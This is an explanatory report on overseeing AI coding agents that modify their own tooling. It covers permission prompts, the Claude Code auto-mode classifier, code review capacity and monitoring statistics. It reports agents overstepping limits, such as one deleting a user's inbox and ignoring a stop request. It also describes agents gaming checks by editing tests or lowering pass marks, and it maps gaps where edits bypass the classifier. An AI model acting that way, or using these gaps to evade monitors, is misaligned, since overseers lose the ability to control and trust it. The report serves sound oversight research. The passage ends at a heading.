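# Overseeing self-improving AI by monitoring patterns, sampling actions and reviewing code

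## What is being overseen when an AI changes its own tools?

Overseeing self-improving AI means checking AI systems that write and change the software they depend on. Most of these systems are agents, which are AI models that pursue a task by taking actions, such as running commands or editing files, with few instructions from a person between steps. When a chatbot suggests code, a person has to copy, run and judge it, whereas an agent runs the code it writes, reads the error message and tries again. *When AI builds itself*, from Claude developer Anthropic, traces the company's move from chatbots to coding agents to the present stage, in which agents run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents.

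Tooling means everything around the model that shapes what an agent does, including the programs it calls, the instructions it loads at the start, notes from earlier work, settings and tests. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Two agents with identical weights can behave quite differently if their tooling differs. For example, an agent can't send email without a program for doing so. A change of tooling therefore deserves attention even when the weights stay the same. An action is one step that has an effect, and a session is the full record of one piece of work, from instruction to result.

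People oversee agents in four main ways. In action approval, a person or another model allows or blocks each action before it runs, as with the familiar permission prompt. Code review means reading a proposed change before it enters the shared codebase. Sampling means closely checking a chosen fraction of actions or sessions and inferring the state of the rest. Pattern monitoring automatically searches many actions for sequences, clusters or trends that need human attention. All four get harder when the agent can edit things that the overseer relies on.

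### How far a change reaches

Self-modification is a change that an AI system makes to its own tooling, or to the code that trains or tests it or its successor. The change can be as small as a one-line reminder or as large as a new model, and researchers have already built agents that rewrite their own programs. It helps to order these changes by how much later behaviour they affect, and to ask whether each would appear in an ordinary code change, which is a list of added and removed lines that a reviewer can read before someone merges it into the shared codebase.

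| What the agent changes | Example | What the change affects | Does a code change show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored notes and instructions | A reminder that a slow test is optional | Every later session that loads the note | Only if the file sits in the shared codebase |
| Tool programs | A script that searches logs or starts jobs | Every agent that calls the script | Yes for a merged script, no for a private copy |
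| Tests and monitoring settings | A lower pass mark, a shorter list of watched commands | The verdict on all later work | Usually yes for tests; often no for settings, which may sit in a database or control panel |
| Training code | The formula that scores a model's answers during training | The next model | Yes for the code, no for its effect on the model |
| Model weights | The output of a new training run | Every session that uses the model | No; a reviewer sees at most a new version number |

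Changes are hardest to see at the two ends of the table, because notes are often too informal to go through the codebase and weights have no lines that a person could read. In between, a reviewer can see which lines changed but may not know what they will do. The length of a change is also a poor guide to how much it will affect. In one incident that Anthropic describes, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs because of one obscure debugging flag.

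Tests and monitoring settings differ from an agent's other tools because overseers use them to judge everything else. With each model release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic warns against reading much into the absolute multiples, since they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code left. The speedups can still be compared across models because the checks and the goal stayed fixed, whereas an agent that could edit the checks could report any speedup.

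Lawyers and engineers draw the boundary of "self-improvement" in different places. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a post on the duties of company directors, separates an agent that revises its plan in the middle of a run from a system that makes lasting changes to its own code, models or training. The post reserves the term recursive self-improvement for systems that meet three conditions: the changes last, each round makes the next more effective, and people have only limited control over the loop. Most notes and scripts in the table would not meet all three, but they still matter for oversight because an agent can make such changes many times a day. For systems at every level, the post's test is whether the system can make material changes without human review of each one, and whether the logs allow the company to reconstruct them afterwards. The post holds a company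 answerable for design choices such as switching off tamper-proof logs to gain speed or letting a model put its own code into live use.

### One action, one change, one session, many sessions

Suppose an agent working in a codebase with a slow test suite writes in its notes file that small edits do not need the full suite. An overseer who looks at that single action sees a harmless-looking edit to a text file. A code reviewer does not see the note, because the notes file is outside the codebase. A person who reads the whole session finds a reasonable decision about a trivial edit. Over the following weeks, the agent loads the note in hundreds of sessions, treats slightly larger edits as small each time, and hardly ever runs the full suite. The overseer can detect this only by counting test runs across many sessions and comparing the count with a baseline, a record of how often the full suite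 ran before.

Monitoring broad patterns can miss problems too. If an agent sends a password to an outside address, that single action is enough to identify the problem, and a trend would show it far too late. If an agent fails a test three times and then edits the test, each step and the resulting code change can look like ordinary work, so the evidence is the order of events in the session. Anthropic appears to design for more than one of these levels of observation. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes one monitor that checks actions before they run and another that analyses activity afterwards, meant to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents.

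### How much there is to oversee

Most of what outsiders know about the scale of these changes comes from developers, who choose what to count. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure covers lines merged to production that the company can trace to Claude, and it probably understates Claude's share because the tracing has gaps and the remaining lines include files that other software generated. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. This broader count may be more relevant to oversight, since much of an agent's tooling plausibly consists of scripts that never reach production.

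According to the same essay, a typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic itself says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that every economic model he tried still implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output, provided that a line of code today is as good and as compact as one from before 2025. Others at METR disagree, and Claude, not another person, checked his mathematics. Reviewing eight times as many lines takes eight times as much reading, regardless of how much research output rose.

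Merged code is also only the part of the work that leaves a permanent text. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes regularly publishing figures on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents' actions and where computing power goes. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning it could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. Anthropic found no measured area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. According to Mint, Anthropic based these ratings on its own work records, including Slack messages.

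An outside assessment followed on 5 November 2026. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, had worked with Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October. Its main number comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index has risen about 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. The calculation includes unreleased models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, but this estimate is very uncertain, Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). People still direct the work, and AI mostly helps by assisting researchers.

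The estimate could be too high or too low. According to Infobae, METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. However, automating more research tasks could push the pace above the estimate. METR's broader judgement is that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though in passages quoted by the newsletter thezvi, METR says it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. In informal polls, staff said they were up to 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

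METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded in a reply carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The assessment deserves more weight than a company's claims about itself, but much less than a result that others can reproduce.

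METR measured the speed of development, not the safety of what agents do. Speed matters to an overseer mainly because a baseline drawn from last spring's agents goes out of date sooner. It also matters for the rules companies set themselves. Anthropic's policy defines a threshold of dramatic acceleration as progress, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes that assessment as a sign that the company already has; she works at METR but took no part in the project. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but find it plausible that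 those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The review came out almost four months after that date.

### How to measure oversight

In an invented example, a company runs a fleet of agents that maintain their own tools. In one day, the fleet runs 1,000 sessions of 200 actions each, for a total of 200,000 actions. Only 20 of those actions, or one in 10,000, are harmful. The fleet also merges 300 changes that day, averaging 150 lines each, for a total of 45,000 lines.

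Coverage is the share of all activity that a method examines at all. The detection rate is the share of harmful actions, among those examined, that the method recognises, and the remainder is the miss rate. If harmful actions are as common in the examined part as elsewhere, the expected number caught is

harmful actions × coverage × detection rate.

If an AI takes 20 harmful actions, a monitor that examines every action but recognises only 10% of the harmful ones catches 2 (20 × 1.0 × 0.1) and misses 18, though its owner can truthfully report that it examines 100% of activity. A slower check that examines only 30% of actions but recognises 90% of the harmful ones it examines catches 5.4 on average (20 × 0.3 × 0.9).

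Real figures can cause the same confusion. Raj gives Anthropic's account of its own platform, in which all of the agents' actions pass through a monitor before they run. In August 2026 the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. If that account is accurate, the monitor covers every action, but outsiders can't calculate its detection rate because they don't know how many of the decisions were harmful. At the same blocking rate, a monitor on the invented fleet would block about four actions a day, so at least 16 of the fleet's 20 harmful actions would run even if every block were correct. This doesn't estimate how well Anthropic's monitor works, because the fleet's rate of harm is made up. A very good monitor would also block almost nothing if the agents were very well behaved.

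The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that a method flags or blocks. Even a low rate produces many false alarms when there are many harmless actions. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions in the invented day and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It catches 18 harmful actions and flags about 200 harmless ones, so roughly one alarm in twelve is real. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it flags about 2,000 harmless actions, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. People who have to review so many false alarms may well stop reading carefully, which lowers the detection rate of the whole arrangement even though the monitor has not changed.

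Oversight takes reviewers' hours and computing power, and it delays harmless work. Latency is the time between an action and the moment a person or system can respond to it. A check that blocks an action before it runs has almost no latency, while a weekly audit may have a latency of days. How much latency matters depends on whether anyone can undo the action and on what the agent does in the meantime. An agent that acts every twenty seconds takes thirty more actions during a ten-minute delay. If the harmful action loosened a monitoring setting, all thirty run under the looser setting.

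## Can every action be approved, by a person or by another model?

A permission prompt shows a person the agent's proposed action and waits for a yes or no. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used these prompts by default until the second half of 2026. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agent products and their safety features, the agent needed permission to run commands, edit files or read files outside its starting folder.

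The best argument for approval prompts is that they come before the agent acts. Code review and sampling examine work the agent has already done, which is too late to stop it from sending an email or deleting a database. With prompts, the company also knows who approved each command. If one destroys something, the company can ask that person what they saw at the time.

An approval requirement works only if the software that carries out the agent's actions enforces it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text, which the model could fail to follow, whereas a permission prompt withholds the action until someone answers.

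Even at ten seconds each, reading the approval prompts for the invented fleet's 200,000 daily actions would take about 556 hours each day. No company will pay for that, so in practice people answer prompts quickly, between other work. The value of approval depends on how well they judge under those conditions.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) directly measures how often people block a dangerous command when asked to approve it. Through a research vendor, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the answer. Only the displayed text changed,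 so approving it did no damage. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic's classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

People also got worse during a session. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked 110. If these testers had served as a second check behind the classifier and answered the same way, they would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

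Anthropic compares this with figures from ordinary use, where users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work. A perfect reviewer of mostly harmless actions would also approve nearly all of them, so the 97% is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks. The rejection rate for plans suggests that people read them and form a view, but it doesn't measure how often they catch harmful ones, since people also reject plans for other reasons, such as preferring a different design. The planted command is better evidence than either percentage because the experimenters knew the right answer.

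Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. Much of the activity therefore ran without manual approval, even when users paid attention to the prompts they saw.

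The study has serious limits. Anthropic commissioned it and used it to justify a change to its own product that makes long unattended runs more practical. The tasks were artificial, and the testers had nothing at stake. A developer whose own production database was at risk would probably check more carefully, though nobody has measured by how much. The dangerous commands were also obvious, and a classifier handles those better than cases that depend on what the user meant. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how many harmless ones the testers or the classifier would have stopped.

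Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those under the classifier. This difference is in the same direction as the experiment's result. But users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect different users doing different work. A model also graded the harm, and the sample excludes sessions that the safety systems did not flag.

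Yan ran an independent experiment with a less lopsided result. The 113 participants had no professional software background, and each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Participants who answered a prompt for every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. In a second group, where a model approved some actions and sent the rest to the participant, people blocked 53.9%. The model had sent all seven overreaching actions to the participants, so a person approved every one that went ahead.

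Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, but the two rates measure different things. Yan described each action in plain language, and the study took about eleven minutes, so participants had little time to tire. Much of the overreach was also mild. Of the people who saw every prompt, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which some users might welcome. The experiments suggest that a person's detection rate depends heavily on how the prompt is worded and how many prompts the person has already seen.

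### Approval by another model

In auto mode, the Claude Code setting that uses the classifier, the software makes most of these decisions instead of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes the order in which it decides.

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, are on a fixed allow-list and run at once. So do actions that match the user's own narrow rules, for example permission to run a code formatter. Auto mode ignores broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.
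2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check by the classifier.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the launch of further agents. In a first stage, the classifier answers yes or no without any reasoning, and its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the action, the classifier looks at the same material again, reasons through it and gives the final decision.
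5. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way, without trying to get around the block. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops and turns to a person. If the agent is running with no user interface, the software ends the process.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. The software removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results of earlier actions, because a web page or file may contain planted instructions, known as prompt injection. A separate probe scans for these before the agent reads the material. Without those results, though, if an agent asks to cancel a particular job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

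The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block. One group covers actions that make a system harder to monitor or defend, such as switching off logs or changing the agent's own permission settings. When an agent delegates work to another agent, the classifier checks the handover, because the second agent would otherwise treat the first one's instructions as if a user had given them. It checks again when the second agent returns its work, but it can then only attach a warning.

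Anthropic tested the design on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' use | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Harmful actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Harmful actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

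The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff because an agent that is wrongly blocked every dozen actions would be tiresome to use. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it sometimes treated a phrase like "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

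The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, about 9 of them misses. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.17 × 0.83/52), or about 5 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% range of roughly 7% to 27%. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples better, puts the true miss rate on such actions between about 9% and 30%. The false-alarm rate was measured on 10,000 actions, so the same method gives a much narrower range of 0.3% to 0.5%.

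These ranges account only for sampling error. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed. If such actions are also harder for a classifier to recognise, the real miss rate is higher than 17%.

Anthropic later had outside firms run tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Some of those attacks came from a set that Anthropic never saw, which makes it less likely that the company had just patched known examples. Trajectory Labs tried 720 prompt injections, and none succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But in the same test, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time even when the models ran with no permission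 checks, so most of the resistance evidently came from the models rather than the classifier.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic reported.

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is a large improvement for people who had switched off approval prompts, but arguably a step back for anyone who reads each one carefully. In August it still recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. But by 12 November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode by default on every plan, although some configurations, including one for health data, still began with manual approval.

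### Edits that skip the classifier

The second step in the list matters most for an agent that changes its own tools, because much of its tooling can sit inside the project folder. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which compares approval systems for coding agents, confirms that a later version of Claude Code still had this gap. In that version, file operations that the software already allows inside the working folder do not go to the classifier.

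Anthropic's reason is that people can review such edits through version control, which records changes to a codebase. Skipping approval saves time on routine work and is sensible for most source code. But it means that only code review checks changes to the project's tooling, and that review happens later, or may not happen at all if version control ignores the file.

The classifier can still catch some of these edits later. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, the run is a shell command, and the classifier is instructed to judge what the script does. But if the agent saves a note in the project folder, such as the earlier one about the slow test suite, the write skips the classifier, and so does every later read, because reading is on the allow-list. When the agent then leaves out the tests, there is no action for anyone to approve. An edit that weakens a test is also hard to catch,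 because the later command that runs the tests looks the same as before.

Similarly, the classifier can apply the rule against changing permission settings only to actions that reach it, so the protection depends on where the settings are and which edits the software allows before the classifier checks them.

### From approving to interrupting

Users were moving away from approving each action well before the default changed. According to Anthropic figures from February 2026, reported by The Decoder, new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9% of turns. Anthropic reads this as a change of strategy, in which beginners approve every step and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step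 in when something looks wrong.

That reading is plausible, but the figures do not prove it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic's text, in The Greek Courier, 2026) notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise may come from users adjusting the product to their taste. People who dislike the agent's independence may also stop using it before they reach 750 sessions. Users interrupt for many reasons, from stopping a dangerous command to adding a detail they forgot. The increase in interruptions shows that experienced users remain involved, but it does not measure their detection rate.

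For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers set limits in advance, worked out plans with the agent and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched the agent at work. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. When they noticed trouble during a run, it was often from an indirect sign, such as a task taking unusually long. The researchers suspect that watching seemed unnecessary because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, so the findings mostly describe one well-equipped company. They also date from a time when agents worked for shorter stretches.

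A year later, in *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. In the survey, which allowed several answers, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary, 52% said they check the result at the end, and 40% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. This fits the earlier interviews, because a developer can interrupt an agent when they notice something and still not be watching for most of the run.

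When asked for permission, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. The claims of careful reading also fit poorly with a measured blocking rate of 13.6%, though the survey's volunteers may care more than most people about permissions. People do pay more attention when the risk is higher. About 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 56% said they would never grant full administrator rights.

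One developer described in an interview how they refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex eventually stopped asking and continued with another approach, and the developer could not tell whether it respected the refusals. The same uncertainty arises with auto mode, which tells a blocked agent to look for an alternative. A prompt records a decision about one command, but the person may have meant to rule out the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users specify whether they are refusing only the command or the whole approach.

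### Which decisions to keep for people

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than badly designed prompts. To judge one step properly, an approver has to know the subject, follow the agent's plan and remember what it has already done. But a stream of mostly routine requests encourages quick, habitual answers, and people do not easily switch to careful thought when an unusual request arrives. They also argue that relying on the agent gradually erodes the skills an overseer needs. They base this on Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

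The evidence is stronger for the claim about habit than for the claim about lost skills. Blocking fell from 17% to 5% within a session, as the claim about habit would predict. The claim about lost skills draws largely on other kinds of automation and on early studies of AI use in tasks such as essay writing. Nobody has yet followed developers for years to see whether their ability to oversee agents declines. Mitchell and colleagues still want people to oversee agents, but they want developers to build in deliberate pauses at important moments and employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their expertise.

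A common response is to ask people for approval less often, mainly for plans and irreversible actions. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people do engage with plans. Salerno and colleagues propose that a prompt should show whether an action can be reversed, and that irreversible ones could require extra confirmation. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that irreversible actions made up only a tiny fraction of the total in Anthropic's February data. If they are that rare, such a policy would be practical. On the invented fleet, if one action in a thousand were irreversible, people would face 200 requests a day instead of 200,000.

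However, Yan's experiment gives some evidence that cutting the number of prompts is not enough to restore attention. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then received about 11 prompts on average instead of 18. Yet they approved 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them, against 40% among people who answered every prompt. The comparison is imperfect because the third group saw prompts only where their own rules called for them, and Yan recruited some of its members after random assignment had ended.

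An agent may not follow the plan that was approved. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed tended to assume that the agent had followed a good plan, and then to review its work less closely. Another model will also usually have to classify which actions are irreversible, and it will make errors of its own. When Yan tested a model that sorted tools by their consequences, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in a prohibited category.

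Self-modification fits this policy poorly. An edit to a test or an instruction file is among the easiest actions to undo, since version control can restore the old text in seconds. But version control cannot easily undo the work that the agent completed and people accepted while a weaker test was in force. A company that requires approval only for irreversible actions would therefore let through most changes that an agent makes to its own tooling. To catch them, it would have to explicitly require approval for changes to permission settings, logs, tests and shared instructions, even when those changes are reversible.

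European law leaves room for this kind of selection. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that may exclude many coding agents. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, interpret outputs, intervene, and override or reverse what the system does. They must also remain alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. That summary includes no duty to approve each action. The duty to guard against automation bias arguably weighs against requiring such approval, since a company whose staff approve prompts by reflex would struggle to show that they were exercising oversight.

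## How much can code review catch when the AI writes most of the code?

A code reviewer reads the added and removed lines, known as a diff, usually with a short description of the change's purpose. The diff leaves out the commands the agent ran, the data it read and the attempts it abandoned. If an agent opens a file of customer passwords while making a one-line fix, the diff shows only the fix.

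Code review still has an advantage over action approval for overseeing self-modification. A change to a shared script, test or instruction file stays in version control, so a reviewer can take an hour over it, ask a colleague, and restore the old version if the change turns out badly. The reviewer also decides before other agents load the new version, although the agent that wrote it may already be running a private copy. Review doesn't cover changes outside the shared codebase, and it depends on someone having time to read the changes.

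### How fast people can read code

Michael Fagan, an engineer at IBM, described formal code inspection in 1976. Members of a small team studied the code separately, then met to go through it at well under 200 lines an hour. In one early project, inspections found about four-fifths of the errors found during development.

The best-known figures for lighter, tool-based review come from a study of about 2,500 reviews at Cisco, which SmartBear published in 2006. Reviewers reported the most defects per line when they read fewer than about 300 lines an hour, took on no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time and stopped after an hour or so. SmartBear sold review software, so it had an interest in the subject. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so the study couldn't measure what share reviewers caught. Some reviewers may also have slowed down because they kept finding problems.

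A rate of 300 lines an hour is therefore a working assumption for careful reading, and a generous one by Fagan's standards. At that rate, reading the 45,000 lines the invented fleet writes each day would take 150 hours, or full eight-hour days for about 19 people. That is only about a quarter of the 556 hours that ten-second approvals would take.

### A million new lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Claude Code runs on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026 its creator used up to about 64 Claude agents at a time to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, a language that rules out many memory errors. Claude Code switched to the new version in June, so Claude had in effect rewritten part of its own tooling. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the creator's own account of the work, which he did as an Anthropic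 employee using a model the company had not yet released.

The old program had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the agents finished in 11 days. At an assumed 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 1,785 hours, or 45 working weeks, to read that much code. Reviewing the new code would take longer, about 3,364 hours, because the change that Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines. At their fastest, the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute, 260 times the assumed reading speed.

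Sumner relied mainly on tests. Bun already had about 60,000 of them, containing more than a million checks, written in a language that works with either version of the program. He merged the port after all the tests had passed on every platform and he had confirmed that they were running. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

He also had two more Claude agents review every piece of code. They received the diff without the author's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewing agent noticed that the program would free a piece of memory while a library was still using it, although the code compiled and looked plausible. Sumner watched the agents' output himself and changed their instructions when a fault kept recurring, such as agents getting code to compile by replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins. He read much of the new code side by side with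 the old, but he doesn't claim to have read all of it.

One early problem would never have appeared in a diff. Several agents shared a folder, and some ran commands that set aside or wiped unsaved work, including that of other agents. Sumner noticed within minutes because he was watching the runs.

By 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, the team knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one, a line that registered a file sat inside a check that Rust removes from finished builds, so the feature worked for developers but broke for users. A person comparing the two versions side by side could easily have missed it. An easier fault to see was a size that an agent had set to 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment marking the number as a placeholder. That mistake lowered the number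 of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded.

Nineteen faults is a small number for a million lines, though it includes only those that someone noticed in eight weeks. A port is also unusually easy to check by this method, because the old program almost always shows what the new one should do. When an agent changes what its tooling is supposed to do, comparing it with the old version can't show whether the change is right, and the agent may also write the tests.

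### What happened to review when output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

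| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of human reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. If we apply the shares in the table to those totals, the number that drew a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people hadn't stopped reviewing. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

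The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the one or two weeks after merging an AI-authored change. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That reasoning is sound for obviously broken changes, because if weaker review had let many through, someone would have had to undo or repair them, and those repairs would appear in the records. AI reviewers may also have caught many of the faults that people used to catch.

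Reverts depend on more than the number of faults, however. The revert share is roughly

faults per pull request × share of faults noticed × share of noticed faults that people fix by reverting.

Reverts would also stay flat if faults doubled while people noticed half as large a share of them. That is possible at a company where no human read a third of the changes. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The measures are especially weak at detecting problems with self-modification. If an agent lowers the pass mark of a test, nothing breaks, so nobody has a reason to revert the change. Flat reverts are therefore decent evidence that AI-written features mostly worked, but almost no evidence about whether safeguards were weakened.

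Data from other projects are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. In the typical quarter, AI pull requests were 8.1 percentage points less likely than others to be formally reviewed by another person. The gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, so a few very prolific people probably account for it. Human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request, including those with no detectable AI use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests by a person working with AI drew no review or comment from anyone else.

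*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those from humans. A study by He and colleagues found about 9% more human comments on AI-authored changes than on others of similar size by the same author. Some reviewers do engage with AI-written code, then. But comments show only that someone responded, and reviewers could discuss naming at length and still miss a serious fault.

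Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who answered, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace with agent-written code. About half said it was hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, so most had no systematic way to see the commands and file reads that a diff doesn't show.

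Careful code review didn't make up for this. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who looked at diffs did tend to be more cautious about destructive commands and sensitive files. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicate, careless and suspicious ones. The survey is better evidence of what developers find difficult than of how often faults get past review.

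### The agent's explanation and the sum of small changes

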